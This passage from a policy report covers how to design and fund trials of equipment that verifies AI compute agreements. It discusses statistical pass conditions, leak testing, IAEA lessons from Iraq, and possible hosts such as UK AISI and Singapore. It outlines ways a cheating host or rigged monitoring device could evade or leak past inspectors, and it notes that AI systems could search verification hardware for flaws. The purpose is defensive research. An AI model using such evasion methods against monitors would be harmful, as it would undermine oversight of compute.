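Equipment that misses about one attack in ten could therefore have produced the same clean record by chance. Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment harms none of its first few patients, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides three by the number of attempts, which gives 10% here.

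Stronger claims require many more attacks. Lowering the upper limit to 5% takes 59 attacks without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. One miss in 30 attacks raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

Automated checks can cover much larger numbers. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 chips, producing zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample, could check about 11,000 of those requests daily. A day without a failed proof would show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be nearly 5 million requests. The estimate is also based on proofs for a fairly small model. A model a hundred times larger might need ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

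O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. A red team breaks both conditions because it changes its method after a failed attack, as the laboratory staff did in FT-34. The chance that an attack goes undetected may therefore be higher on the thirtieth attempt than on the first. A state could also practise on a replica beforehand and learn in the same way.

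Attacks may also be too similar. If the 30 attempts are variations on five tricks, and each trick either always works or always fails, the trial amounts to only five independent tests. The upper limit on the miss rate then rises from 9.5% to about 45%.

A state would choose its best attack, so the average miss rate may be the wrong measure. Equipment that catches 29 kinds of attack and always misses the thirtieth has an average miss rate of about 3%, but a well-informed host would get away with cheating every time. Organizers should report results separately for each kind of attack and test the kinds most likely to succeed several times each.

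A sensible trial would have two phases. In the first, attackers experiment freely, the builders repair what they can, and nobody calculates a miss rate. In the second, the builders stop changing the equipment, and the trial measures the miss rate on a new set of sealed attacks. If the builders repair the equipment after that, it would need to be tested again, because the earlier results apply to the unrepaired version.

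### False accusations

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce five false accusations on average across 500 inspections of honest hosts, with a 99% chance of at least one. If five of the 500 hosts were cheating and the inspectors caught 77% of them, they would accuse about four cheats and five honest hosts, so fewer than half of their accusations would be right.

To keep the chance of any false accusation in 500 inspections below 5%, the false-accusation rate would have to be about one in 10,000 inspections. By the rule of three, a trial would need 30,000 inspections of honest parties without a false accusation to demonstrate that rate, and no government will pay for that many. Organizers can instead measure the false-alarm rate of each automated check, which can run thousands of times, and then test whether a second examination clears honest parties that the checks flagged.

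Under ISO's (2022) international standard for audit sampling, auditors set a tolerable share of defects and a confidence level in advance, then draw a second sample if the first is inconclusive. The standard is designed to limit both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection. It also allows smaller samples when the auditor has good reason to trust the other side, but rivals should start at its lowest level of trust.

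If two examinations each have a 1% false-alarm rate and fail independently, only one honest host in 10,000 would fail both. However, a software bug would probably cause the same false alarm twice, so the second examination should use different equipment or people. A second examination could also clear a host that cheated. If it confirms 90% of real violations, the overall detection rate falls from 77% to 69%.

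Some discrepancies are normal. At a site that holds only separate items, such as fuel rods, the IAEA expects the records to match exactly and investigates any difference. At plants that handle loose material, such as powder or liquid, it expects a difference because every measurement has some error. Servers can be counted like fuel rods, so a missing server always needs an explanation. Chip-hours have to be measured, like powder, so a few missing ones may not need explaining.

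Normal measurement error can be as large as the violation inspectors are looking for. The IAEA expects plutonium reprocessing plants to balance their accounts with an uncertainty of about 1%. A plant that handled 800 kilograms between two inventories would have an uncertainty of 8 kilograms, which is one "significant quantity", or roughly enough for a nuclear weapon. An AI trial should convert every percentage error into the number of chips that could go undetected at the largest site under the agreement.

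Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. Even if only one check in a million failed by accident, there would be a few unexplained mismatches every day. He wants the parties to agree on an escalation procedure that reliably attributes each mismatch to either error or malice. A trial could test the procedure by planting both faults and violations, then recording how many the two sides classify correctly and how long they take.

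### Measuring leaks

Organizers can measure leaks by having a separate team try to discover the host's secrets from what the inspectors received. The procedure could work as follows:

1. Before the trial, the host gives a neutral custodian a sealed list of what must stay secret. It ranks each item by how much harm its exposure would do.
2. The host adds some invented secrets chosen at random, such as which of 16 model sizes it is running that day.
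3. The inspectors do their work. Organizers copy everything they receive, including notes, readings, hashes, error messages and the time each message arrived. They also interview the inspectors about what they saw and heard.
4. A team that never visited the site gets this material and a fixed period in which to work out the secrets. A control team tries the same thing using only public information.
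5. The custodian opens the list and counts what each team recovered.

The trial needs a control team because an expert might guess a chip count or a network layout without any leak. The invented secrets also help, because nobody can learn them from another source. A team that guessed among 16 model sizes would be right once or twice in 20 runs, so a team that was right ten times would almost certainly have found a leak.

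A separate team also finds things the inspectors overlooked. In FT-34, neither the inspectors nor the classification specialists who watched them spent weeks combining small clues, as an intelligence service would.

An inspector's device could deliberately leak information by hiding a message in its ordinary output. Cankaya's tap sends no timestamps for this reason, since nobody could verify their last digits. He also warns that a malicious device could leak information by failing on purpose, so both sides need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

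The limit has to be low, because the device could leak information by choosing which checks fail as well as how many. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose three failures among 300 checks, so three failures could carry about 22 bits (log₂ of 4.5 million). That is far too little to steal a model's weights, which run to trillions of bits, but it could reveal a chip count or identify a customer. Cankaya thinks a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter where the checking machines handle the host's most sensitive data. A trial should include some rigged devices to test whether the host notices.

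The result is a minimum estimate of what a foreign service could learn from the material, because the service could combine the material with stolen documents or keep it until better methods of analysis exist. If the team recovers nothing, the host has learned only that one group failed in a limited time.

### Time, effort and recovery

Organizers should measure time to detection from the start of the violation. In UK AISI's cyber evaluation, for example, the first alert came three days after the unsanctioned actions began. Organizers should compare this delay with the time the violation needs to succeed. Twenty servers would need about six months to complete the banned training run, so inspections after two and four months would give two chances to find them. If each inspection has a 77% chance of finding them, the chance that at least one does is about 95%, provided the same disguise doesn't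 fool the inspectors twice.

The IAEA describes inspection effort by how often inspectors carry out an activity and how thoroughly. Suppose a team needs 20 minutes to examine one server. Examining the 140 servers would take 47 hours, which fits within the 84 hours that chemical inspectors have. Examining the 278 servers needed when recognition is poor would take 93 hours, so the site would need a second team. Better instruments could therefore save enough of the inspectors' time to justify their cost.

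A trial should measure how long the equipment takes to install and how much computing the host loses to it, as well as its price. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, not years. Once the equipment is running, organizers should compare how much useful work the servers complete with and without it. For example, Amodo's time estimates for a GB200 system imply that if inspectors required a weekly memory wipe, the host would lose about 0.4% of its computing time if the wipe left out the disks, and 14% or more if it included them.

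A trial should test repeatability in two ways. In the first test, a second team analyzes the same records with the same method. It should nearly always reach the same finding, and a disagreement suggests vague instructions or careless work. In the second test, the second team draws its own sample, so some disagreement is inevitable. For example, two teams that each have a 77% chance of catching a violation will disagree about 35% of the time, and organizers should look for disagreement beyond what chance explains.

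Recovery from monitoring failures is easy to leave out of a trial because nobody wants to break working equipment. Organizers should cut power to a tap, damage a seal or lose a day of records without warning the inspectors, then measure how long it takes to restore monitoring. Inspectors can recount the servers after a gap, but they can't account for the chip-hours during it. At a site with 1,000 eight-chip servers, a six-hour gap leaves 48,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 7 × 10²² operations. That is 7% of the limit in the example, so about 15 such gaps could hide a complete forbidden run.

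### Four stages of readiness

Engineers often rate the maturity of equipment using technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed. At level 4 a component works in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic environment, at level 7 a prototype works in its operational environment, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use.

The scale is a poor guide to verification because it does not account for whether anyone is trying to defeat the equipment. The network taps at Deutsche Börse have reached level 9 for monitoring a stock exchange but are at a very early stage as tools for checking a rival state. The four stages below are a synthesis, and their pass conditions are illustrative. Lucid Computing coined the second stage's name to describe a complete system that outsiders have attacked on working machines.

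| Stage | What happens | Illustrative pass condition | Nearest readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory component | Attackers get the design and several copies of one device | No miss in 59 sealed attacks, and a second laboratory gets the same result | 4 |
| Attacked pilot | Outsiders attack a complete system on servers doing real work | No miss in 30 sealed violations above the agreed size, and no false alarm in 300 honest checks | 6 |
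| Mock inspection | Inspectors visit a site whose host guards real secrets | Two teams judge six sealed cases correctly within 84 hours, and the leak team recovers nothing critical | 7 |
| Trial between rivals | Each side hosts the other and sometimes breaks the rules on instruction | Both sides accept the score, the explanation of each anomaly and the secrets exposed | 7 or 8 |

The later stages are more realistic but provide weaker statistics. Six correct findings out of six are still compatible with an error rate of 39%, and a trial between rivals might include only two or three cases. Governments would have to rely on the first two stages for error rates and use the last two to test whether people can use the equipment under pressure. A perfect score in a mock inspection therefore can't make up for skipping the red team.

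A new attack, a redesigned device or a new generation of chips could also send a system's equipment back to the first or second stage, while its rules for visitors stay at the third. Amodo describes progress in the field as climbing a ladder of robustness and precision, but changes in AI hardware keep adding rungs.

Harack and colleagues forecast that five years of serious effort would make data center rules verifiable. Pass conditions would also let governments check this forecast stage by stage and see early if one part of the work was falling behind.

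### Who should set the thresholds

Governments should decide what size of violation matters, since that is a political choice, and how many misses and false accusations they can accept. A government that fears a secret training run will want few misses, while one that expects frequent inspections will worry more about false accusations. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the underlying danger, a question that needs separate analysis.

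Statisticians can then turn those choices into numbers of servers, attacks and honest checks. The IAEA already uses detection probability both to plan inspections and to evaluate them (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022, *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*). Hosts should write the lists of secrets, because only they know which disclosures would hurt them. But a host could make any inspection fail by listing almost everything, so the other side should be able to challenge the ranking through the custodian.

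Companies that build the equipment should advise on what is achievable and let others set the thresholds. Amodo has asked governments and companies to say which claims matter most. Lucid published targets before its trial, which is good practice, but a treaty trial should not use targets that the builder chose.

All of this has to happen before the trial, because afterward each side will know which threshold suits it. A government that wants the agreement could call a 10% miss rate adequate, and one that opposes it could demand 1%.

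Organizers also need to set the number of attacks in advance. Equipment that misses 10% of attacks will rarely catch all of the first 30. But if testing continues until the equipment catches 30 in a row, it will eventually do so, after about 226 attacks on average. The organizers could then truthfully announce that it caught the last 30 attacks, without disclosing the 20 or so it missed earlier.

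## What a successful cooperative trial does not show

An AI trial could meet every pass condition its organizers set and still be a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty. The objection runs as follows:

1. In a cooperative trial, the host has agreed to take part, the inspectors know which computers to check, and the attackers have limited time and money.
2. A government that breaks a treaty wants to deceive the inspectors. It may use a site they have never heard of, and it can draw on a state's budget and intelligence services.
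3. Success in the trial is good evidence about the treaty only if these differences do not affect whether the method works.
4. For many methods, they do.
5. A method that succeeds in a trial may therefore fail under a treaty.

Step 4 holds more for some methods than for others. Comparing two hashes gives the same result whether the host is friendly or hostile, but interviewing the host's engineers does not.

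The argument also undermines passes much more than failures. If a small team with two weeks can defeat a network tap, a state can too, so a trial can refute a method even when it cannot prove one. Suppose governments think there is a 30% chance that a tap would withstand a state. A tap that good would pass the trial 95% of the time. A worse one would pass 50% of the time against a weak red team and 10% of the time against a strong one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the tap would withstand a state:

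| Red team | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45% | 4% |
| Strong | 80% | 2% |

Even if the tap withstands the weak team, it would probably not withstand an attack by a state. If it fails against either team, the version tested would almost certainly not withstand such an attack, though the builders may be able to repair it.

### A host that wants to pass

Delegates at the 2011 London workshop on the UK–Norway Initiative observed that hosts and inspectors both have an incentive to make verification succeed, because failure would reflect badly on the whole process. In a presentation, the UK government credited "trust and determination" and a "good relationship" with helping the partners through early difficulties. Norway and the United Kingdom also list the host's active help among the things that raised their inspectors' confidence, but a host that is cheating can withdraw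 that help or fake it.

Inspectors in Iraq had no such relationship. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could help make a nuclear weapon, and told the IAEA to check. According to Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the second inspection team went to a military camp to find huge magnets used for enriching uranium. Iraqi officials kept the team out for three days, and by the time they let it in, the magnets were gone.

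The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. During the argument at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment, which the team photographed.

An exercise with a willing host would not have prepared the team for this. The inspectors also relied on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and neither the United States nor China would grant such powers over its data centers.

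A treaty can reduce the problem by attaching consequences to obstruction. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation, and make the refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to win every dispute over access.

But refusal can be ambiguous. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. Other governments can treat that reply as an excuse or as a real grievance, and no instrument can determine which it is.

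### From 16 chips to 100,000

Some results from Lucid's 16-chip test site would carry over to a site with 100,000 chips. For example, a design flaw in one control module is present in every copy, so attackers need only a few copies to find it. But problems with installation, repair and staffing mostly appear at large scale.

Suppose each monitoring device breaks down once every five years on average. Lucid's two servers, each with a control module and a network card, would have about one breakdown during the 18-month project. A site with 100,000 chips and 25,000 devices would have about 14 a day. Each breakdown would leave a gap in the evidence that a host could exploit, and the trial's staff would have had almost no practice at handling breakdowns.

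Governments also underestimate how long inspections take. In 1991 they generally expected the IAEA to finish its work in Iraq within a few months, according to *Timeline IRAQ* by Baute (2004), who later ran the agency's Iraq office. The agency began with a core team of three professionals. Removing or destroying nearly all the forbidden material, equipment and buildings took until early 1994.

Scale can help inspectors too, because a larger violation needs more accomplices, any of whom might report it. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of exposure would be about 10% with ten accomplices and 87% with 200. The real figures might be much lower, since a state would choose loyal staff and punish informers, and a trial on two servers cannot measure them.

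### What inspectors missed in Iraq

A perfect check of declared sites gives no evidence about undeclared ones. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center, south of Baghdad, twice a year. They could enter only four places among its hundreds of buildings, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory. Hansard (1990) records that on November 27, 1990, the agency announced that it could account for all the nuclear material under its safeguards in Iraq.

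The announcement was probably correct. After the war, the first inspection team quickly located most of that material, including highly enriched uranium that the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. But Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium and a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya, and its weapons program had gone undetected for a decade.

Iraq hid nuclear work even in buildings it had declared. A 1991 United Nations inspection report describes a secret Iraqi program to make uranium oxide, irradiate it in the IRT-5000 reactor and separate a few grams of plutonium. That reactor was one of the four places the inspectors had been visiting.

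The IAEA responded by changing what it looked for. In Iraq it made unannounced visits and wiped surfaces for stray particles. Its governing board confirmed that inspectors should check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. By February 1993 the agency's findings did not match North Korea's declaration. The agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. A reform program that began at the end of 1993 led the agency to assess each country's nuclear program as a whole instead of one facility at a time.

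In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it provide more information and give inspectors wider access. Baute argues that with such powers the inspectors would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, which the agency already visited, but less so for a place like Tarmiya.

Iran is a second example. David Kay, a former chief inspector in Iraq, told the Arms Control Association that the IAEA had failed to identify Iran's secret nuclear program for about 18 years. Iran had not accepted the protocol during that time, so its case shows that the wider powers are of little use against a country that has not agreed to them, but not that they fail in a country that has.

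A trial at a declared data center resembles the visits to those four places at Tuwaitha. The best argument for such trials is that good checks at declared sites force a cheat to build elsewhere, which costs more and may leave traces. Iraq claimed that Tarmiya made transformers, but inspectors noticed that the site had far more electrical equipment than that would explain. An AI cluster disguised as a factory might be exposed in the same way. But the inspectors saw the equipment at Tarmiya only after the war, when they were already inside the site.

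### After the trial ends

A trial tests equipment only against the attacks available at the time. Scher and Thiergart list highly capable AI among the main difficulties for verification. A human red team might try a few dozen attacks on a device, but an AI system with access to the published design could search for flaws continuously, and a trial cannot include AI systems that don't exist yet. Builders could use the same systems to find flaws first, but because an attacker might need only one flaw, they would have to find nearly all of them.

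Methods that experts have dismissed can also become practical. The United States had abandoned Iraq's magnetic enrichment process decades earlier, and some accounts of the Iraqi program called the process obsolete. Thorne disagreed, because advances in computers and magnets could make it much more effective for a country that did not care about cost. Similarly, an AI trial that omits training over slow connections because it is inefficient today might miss the method a party uses to cheat in three years.

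Experienced staff also leave, so a trial's results will be much less useful if only the people who took part can explain them. By the end of 1993, the IAEA's Iraq team had lost everyone except its leader, and newcomers had to rebuild its knowledge. The team then put its information into databases, which helped it resume inspections in 2002 after more staff had left.

### What better design can change

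Organizers can narrow each of these gaps by making a trial less cooperative, larger or more frequent.

| Change to the trial | Gap it narrows | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attackers with a secret plan | Motive | The host has still agreed to let them attack |
| Prizes for undetected cheating | Motive | A prize is worth far less than a military advantage |
| Surprise visits | Motive | The host knows that a trial is under way |
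| A series of larger sites | Scale | Owners of the largest sites may refuse |
| Hidden clusters that inspectors must find | Scope | A state may hide its clusters in ways the organizers did not think of |
| New tests whenever chips or software change | Time | Future attackers may be better |

Arms control exercises have begun to address secret activity. Norway's radiation safety authority, DSA, describes an exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in which teams from Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States examined how continuous monitoring of nuclear facilities could help show that a country was not secretly making or maintaining weapons. Earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections. Continuous monitoring should reveal more about what happens at a known site between visits, but it would still miss a site that nobody was monitoring.

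Of the differences between a trial and a real inspection, scale is probably the easiest to reduce, because money and willing hosts can make a trial larger. The difference in motive is harder to reduce, because no trial can give its host the incentives of a government that expects a secret model to decide a war.

### False confidence

A passed trial could make governments less careful. On December 11, 1990, two weeks after the IAEA's announcement about Iraq, a British member of Parliament asked the government to seek a report on how reliable the agency's inspections were. Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, refused, saying "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990). Eleven months later he acknowledged that Iraq had circumvented those safeguards, although the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of declared material (Hansard,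 1991).

The discovery severely shook public confidence in the nonproliferation system, according to *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime*, an article in *Arms Control Today*. The damage seems to have lasted, since Baute complained in 2004 that some people were still citing the early failures as proof that the agency could not provide credible assurance.

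In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. It was right, but the United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* calls ignoring the inspectors a fatal mistake. Earlier inspection failures were at most one reason for the decision, and Baute also blames the agency for publicizing its work too little. But the episode suggests that false confidence can do harm twice, first when inspectors miss a violation and later when governments disbelieve an accurate report.

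The best protection against false confidence is to publish a trial's limits with its result. Lucid Computing has listed its limits in advance, including that its equipment cannot monitor undeclared computers. A politician may still announce only that the equipment passed. But canceling the trial would not prevent false confidence, because governments could place just as much faith in equipment that nobody had attacked.

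### Trials as a reason to wait

Opponents of an agreement could use trials to delay it. If the equipment fails, they can say that verification is impossible. If it passes, they can point to any of the four gaps and demand a larger or more realistic trial. Because no trial closes all the gaps, they could do this forever. The nearest precedent is from the dispute over nuclear testing, in which some American officials reportedly hoped that work on CORRTEX would hold off pressure for a complete test ban.

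Pass conditions agreed in advance would make this tactic more obvious. Negotiators can also start with methods that need less testing. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready, and that governments could start sending inspectors to count chips immediately. Baker and colleagues say the same of whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need relatively little preparation. An agreement could begin with these methods and add taps or attestation after those tools had passed their trials.

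Postponing trials until governments want an agreement would cause a longer delay, because most of the technical methods need years of development. A failed trial can also speed up the work by showing what needs to be fixed. The IAEA's failure in Iraq was far worse than a failed trial, but it led to the Additional Protocol within six years.

Waiting for a perfect method also leaves governments without inspectors in the meantime. Iraq had none for nearly four years after December 1998. Satellite images could not show whether the country had resumed nuclear work, and defectors' stories were often impossible to check. By 2002, Baute writes, people were accepting even the most pessimistic readings of unclear intelligence without question.

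## Who could host and fund AI verification trials

If trials are to start before governments want an agreement, somebody has to host them and somebody has to pay. A host needs five things:

- AI servers similar to the ones an agreement would cover
- attackers skilled enough to stand in for a state
- legal authority over a site, including the power to admit foreign visitors and let them tamper with equipment
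- protection for the site's secrets
- credibility with both sides

No candidate has all five. As of the end of November 2026, no government appears to have announced plans to host or pay for a joint verification trial. Lucid's test site is inside a government-funded institute, but no rival government is involved.

### A field of 15 people, or 50

Few people could run a trial. tomsmilton, Amodo's director, counts about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than three projects with more than five full-time staff. IFP puts the number of people at barely 50 and calls even that optimistic. Both figures could be right, because tomsmilton counts only full-time engineers, while IFP counts people working on technical verification, which could include part-timers and academics. Neither explains how it was counted, and both could easily miss people doing secret government work.

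His estimate that the field has spent less than £15 million also covers only technical research aimed at international coordination, so it leaves out what chip makers spend on security for ordinary customers. A low estimate helps his argument that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead, and Amodo could receive some of that money. But IFP, which doesn't sell verification equipment, also describes the field as tiny.

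Hardware is expensive by comparison. IFP says one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. At about $1.33 to the pound, £15 million would buy at most six of the racks that IFP prices at more than $3 million each.

A small trial would spend more on people than on hardware. If it used two servers at $300,000 each and employed 12 engineers and attackers for a year at $250,000 each, the staff would cost $3 million, five times as much as the servers. Donated chips would therefore help most with rack-scale trials, while a trial on a few servers would mainly need money for salaries.

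### CAISI and the proposed consortium

IFP wants CAISI to lead an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) jointly with industry. AIVEC would give grants, arrange test hardware, run the cheating contest and coordinate a pilot data center. It would also advise diplomats on which claims could be checked with equipment. AIVEC remains a proposal. NIST already runs an AI Consortium, but Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six task groups, none of which deals with international agreements.

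The best argument for this arrangement is that it provides access to hardware and companies. AI developers and cloud companies could lend chips, and CAISI already tests their models. CAISI can also bring in national security specialists from other agencies (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A purely charitable consortium is possible, but IFP thinks government leadership may be necessary to get rival companies to collaborate closely.

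CAISI's budget is an immediate problem. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so one rack would use up about 30% of that. IFP wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The first benchmark from its research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, came out 20 months after they announced the partnership, and tamper-resistant hardware could easily take longer.

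AIVEC's main weakness is credibility in Beijing. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement might reduce foreign confidence in the technology, but considers a fast start more important than international support. That trade-off is reasonable for early prototypes but riskier for equipment that China would have to install, because Chinese engineers might insist on redesigning it from scratch.

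### UK AISI and Britain's public computers

Amodo's director wants UK AISI to set up a verification team, fund outside groups and host joint experiments with companies and other governments in 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, would supply the attackers, and public machines such as Isambard could serve as test sites. This is probably the strongest programme any one government could assemble quickly. The New York Times puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, some from intelligence agencies, and Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million.

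HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package on October 24, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that it includes an extra £120 million for UK AISI's testing and research. The £10 million project suggested by Amodo's director would cost a twelfth of that, but nothing announced so far appears to reserve any of the money for verification trials.

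Britain depends on American companies for access to leading models. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Dependence on American companies matters less for verification than for model testing, because a team can attack a network tap on a British server running an open-weight model.

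Britain's alliances are a bigger obstacle. It wants to be an "honest broker" on AI (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*), but it also belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A British-Canadian agreement described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* provides for sharing sensitive AI security reports through Five Eyes channels. A Chinese team would have to assume that anything it revealed in Britain might reach Washington. Britain is therefore a better host for trials among allies than for the first trial with China.

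### Defense research agencies

Defense agencies have skilled attackers, secure sites and experience with arms control trials such as the 1967 dismantlement test. IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes of AI verification systems. IFP cites Project Vela, which DARPA ran during the Cold War to monitor Soviet nuclear tests.

These agencies have reason to keep the flaws they find secret, and foreign governments would distrust equipment from a rival's military. They are therefore more useful for supplying attackers than for hosting trials, especially if each side brings its own attackers.

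### Neutral states

Singapore has shown that it can bring the right people together. In May 2026 it organized a scientific meeting on AI safety that produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, along with researchers from UK AISI and a Chinese government research academy. Because a neutral state controls its own territory, it could also admit both teams, protect them from prosecution for attacking the equipment and expel anyone who broke the rules.

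However, agreeing on research priorities is much easier than hosting two foreign hacking teams, and the contributors took part as individuals. Singapore would probably have to borrow hardware and expert attackers. It would also need American permission for some chips, so Washington could stop the trial.

The main argument for Switzerland is Geneva's history of hosting arms control and AI talks. The city is also due to host an AI summit in 2027, where Amodo's director wants verification to be a central topic. But Geneva may not have a suitable cluster of AI chips. Either country could offer a building and legal protection now and let the two sides bring the equipment.

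### The Shanghai organization and other international bodies

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. WAICO's best qualification for hosting trials is China's support, since Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a procedure that its own organization had tested. WAICO could also include developing countries in the trials that might later host large data centers.

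WAICO has the opposite problem from AIVEC, because it is based in China and press reports do not name the United States among its founding members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. Its stated aims are broad cooperation and safe, fair AI, and no inspection role is mentioned. A useful first step would be for WAICO to send observers to a trial elsewhere.

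The network of government AI institutes that ran the joint agent tests has more technical experience but no Chinese member. IFP suggests that it work with Chinese counterparts on common verification techniques. That could be easier than asking either country to join an organization its rival started.

### Universities and charities

Academics don't have to wait for a summit, and they usually want to publish. New York has launched a research center at Binghamton University with a mandate to test advanced AI systems independently (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). Some of the staff and computers used to test models could also be used to attack verification equipment, although the work is different.

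Charities can help pay for work that governments don't fund. In 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canadian government bodies, charities, Amazon and Anthropic among the fund's backers. This one fund in a neighboring field raised about as much as the highest estimate of what the whole verification field had spent. A similar pool could pay for trials without leaving any one backer in control.

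Universities lack secure sites and cannot oblige a company to open its data center. IFP also says that much of the work needs infrastructure that individual university labs cannot afford. It suggests X-Labs, a program to which the US National Science Foundation has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years. That money covers many fields, and none of it appears to have gone to verification trials so far.

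The table compares the candidates on the five requirements. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

| Candidate | Hardware | Attackers | Authority over a site | Protection of secrets | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AIVEC | Good if companies lend it | Good, through other agencies | Needs owners' consent | Good | Weak in Beijing |
| UK AISI | Fair | Very good | Good at public sites | Good | Good in Washington, doubtful in Beijing |
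| Defense agency | Good | Best | Good at its own sites | Best | Weak with any rival |
| Singapore or Switzerland | Would need to borrow | Would need to invite | Best | Untested | Best available |
| WAICO | None known | None known | None known | Untested | Weak in Washington |
| University or charity | Limited | Few | Its own premises only | Weak | Fair with both, but little political weight |

The most practical arrangement for a US–China trial would combine several of these hosts and funders. Singapore could provide the site, each government could send attackers, and a charitable fund could buy old servers and pay a neutral custodian to keep the records. This would work for a trial attack on a single device, but not for a test inside an AI company's data center, because only the company or its government could grant access.

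### National or international inspectors

A trial also has to use the kind of inspector a treaty would use. Two teams studied this in April 2026: Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, and Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues in *Who Watches?*. Both used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 provisions for checking compliance in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the two papers.

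| Type of agreement | Parties inspect each other | An institution inspects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |

When an agreement has only two parties, they nearly always inspect each other. Under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy with more countries, since the number of inspector-host pairings rises from two with two parties to 812 (29 × 28) with 29. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

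Even so, slightly more than half of the multilateral provisions rely on the parties. The data cover what negotiators chose but not whether it worked, and they count each provision separately, so agreements with many provisions carry more weight. Both analyses came out of a short research event, so their findings are preliminary.

Chennery and colleagues found that institutions handled only 21 of the 99 provisions in the data but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. An accusation is probably more acceptable when the accuser does not also conduct the search. But governments are often reluctant to accuse anyone, especially a country with a powerful protector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger some inspections automatically. A trial would have to measure false alarms before any government accepted automatic triggers.

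Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing AI companies directly and build toward an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a treaty with many members needs a new organization that uses continuous remote monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backup. Historical precedent favors having national teams run a first US–China trial while international staff observe to learn the job.

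An international body would struggle to hire senior AI engineers. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A salary budget of $1 million would pay for about 8 to 12 inspectors, but at most two of those engineers. Governments and companies could lend specialists for a few months at a time, but an inspector on loan from an AI company should not inspect that company's competitors.

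### Who controls the attackers and the results

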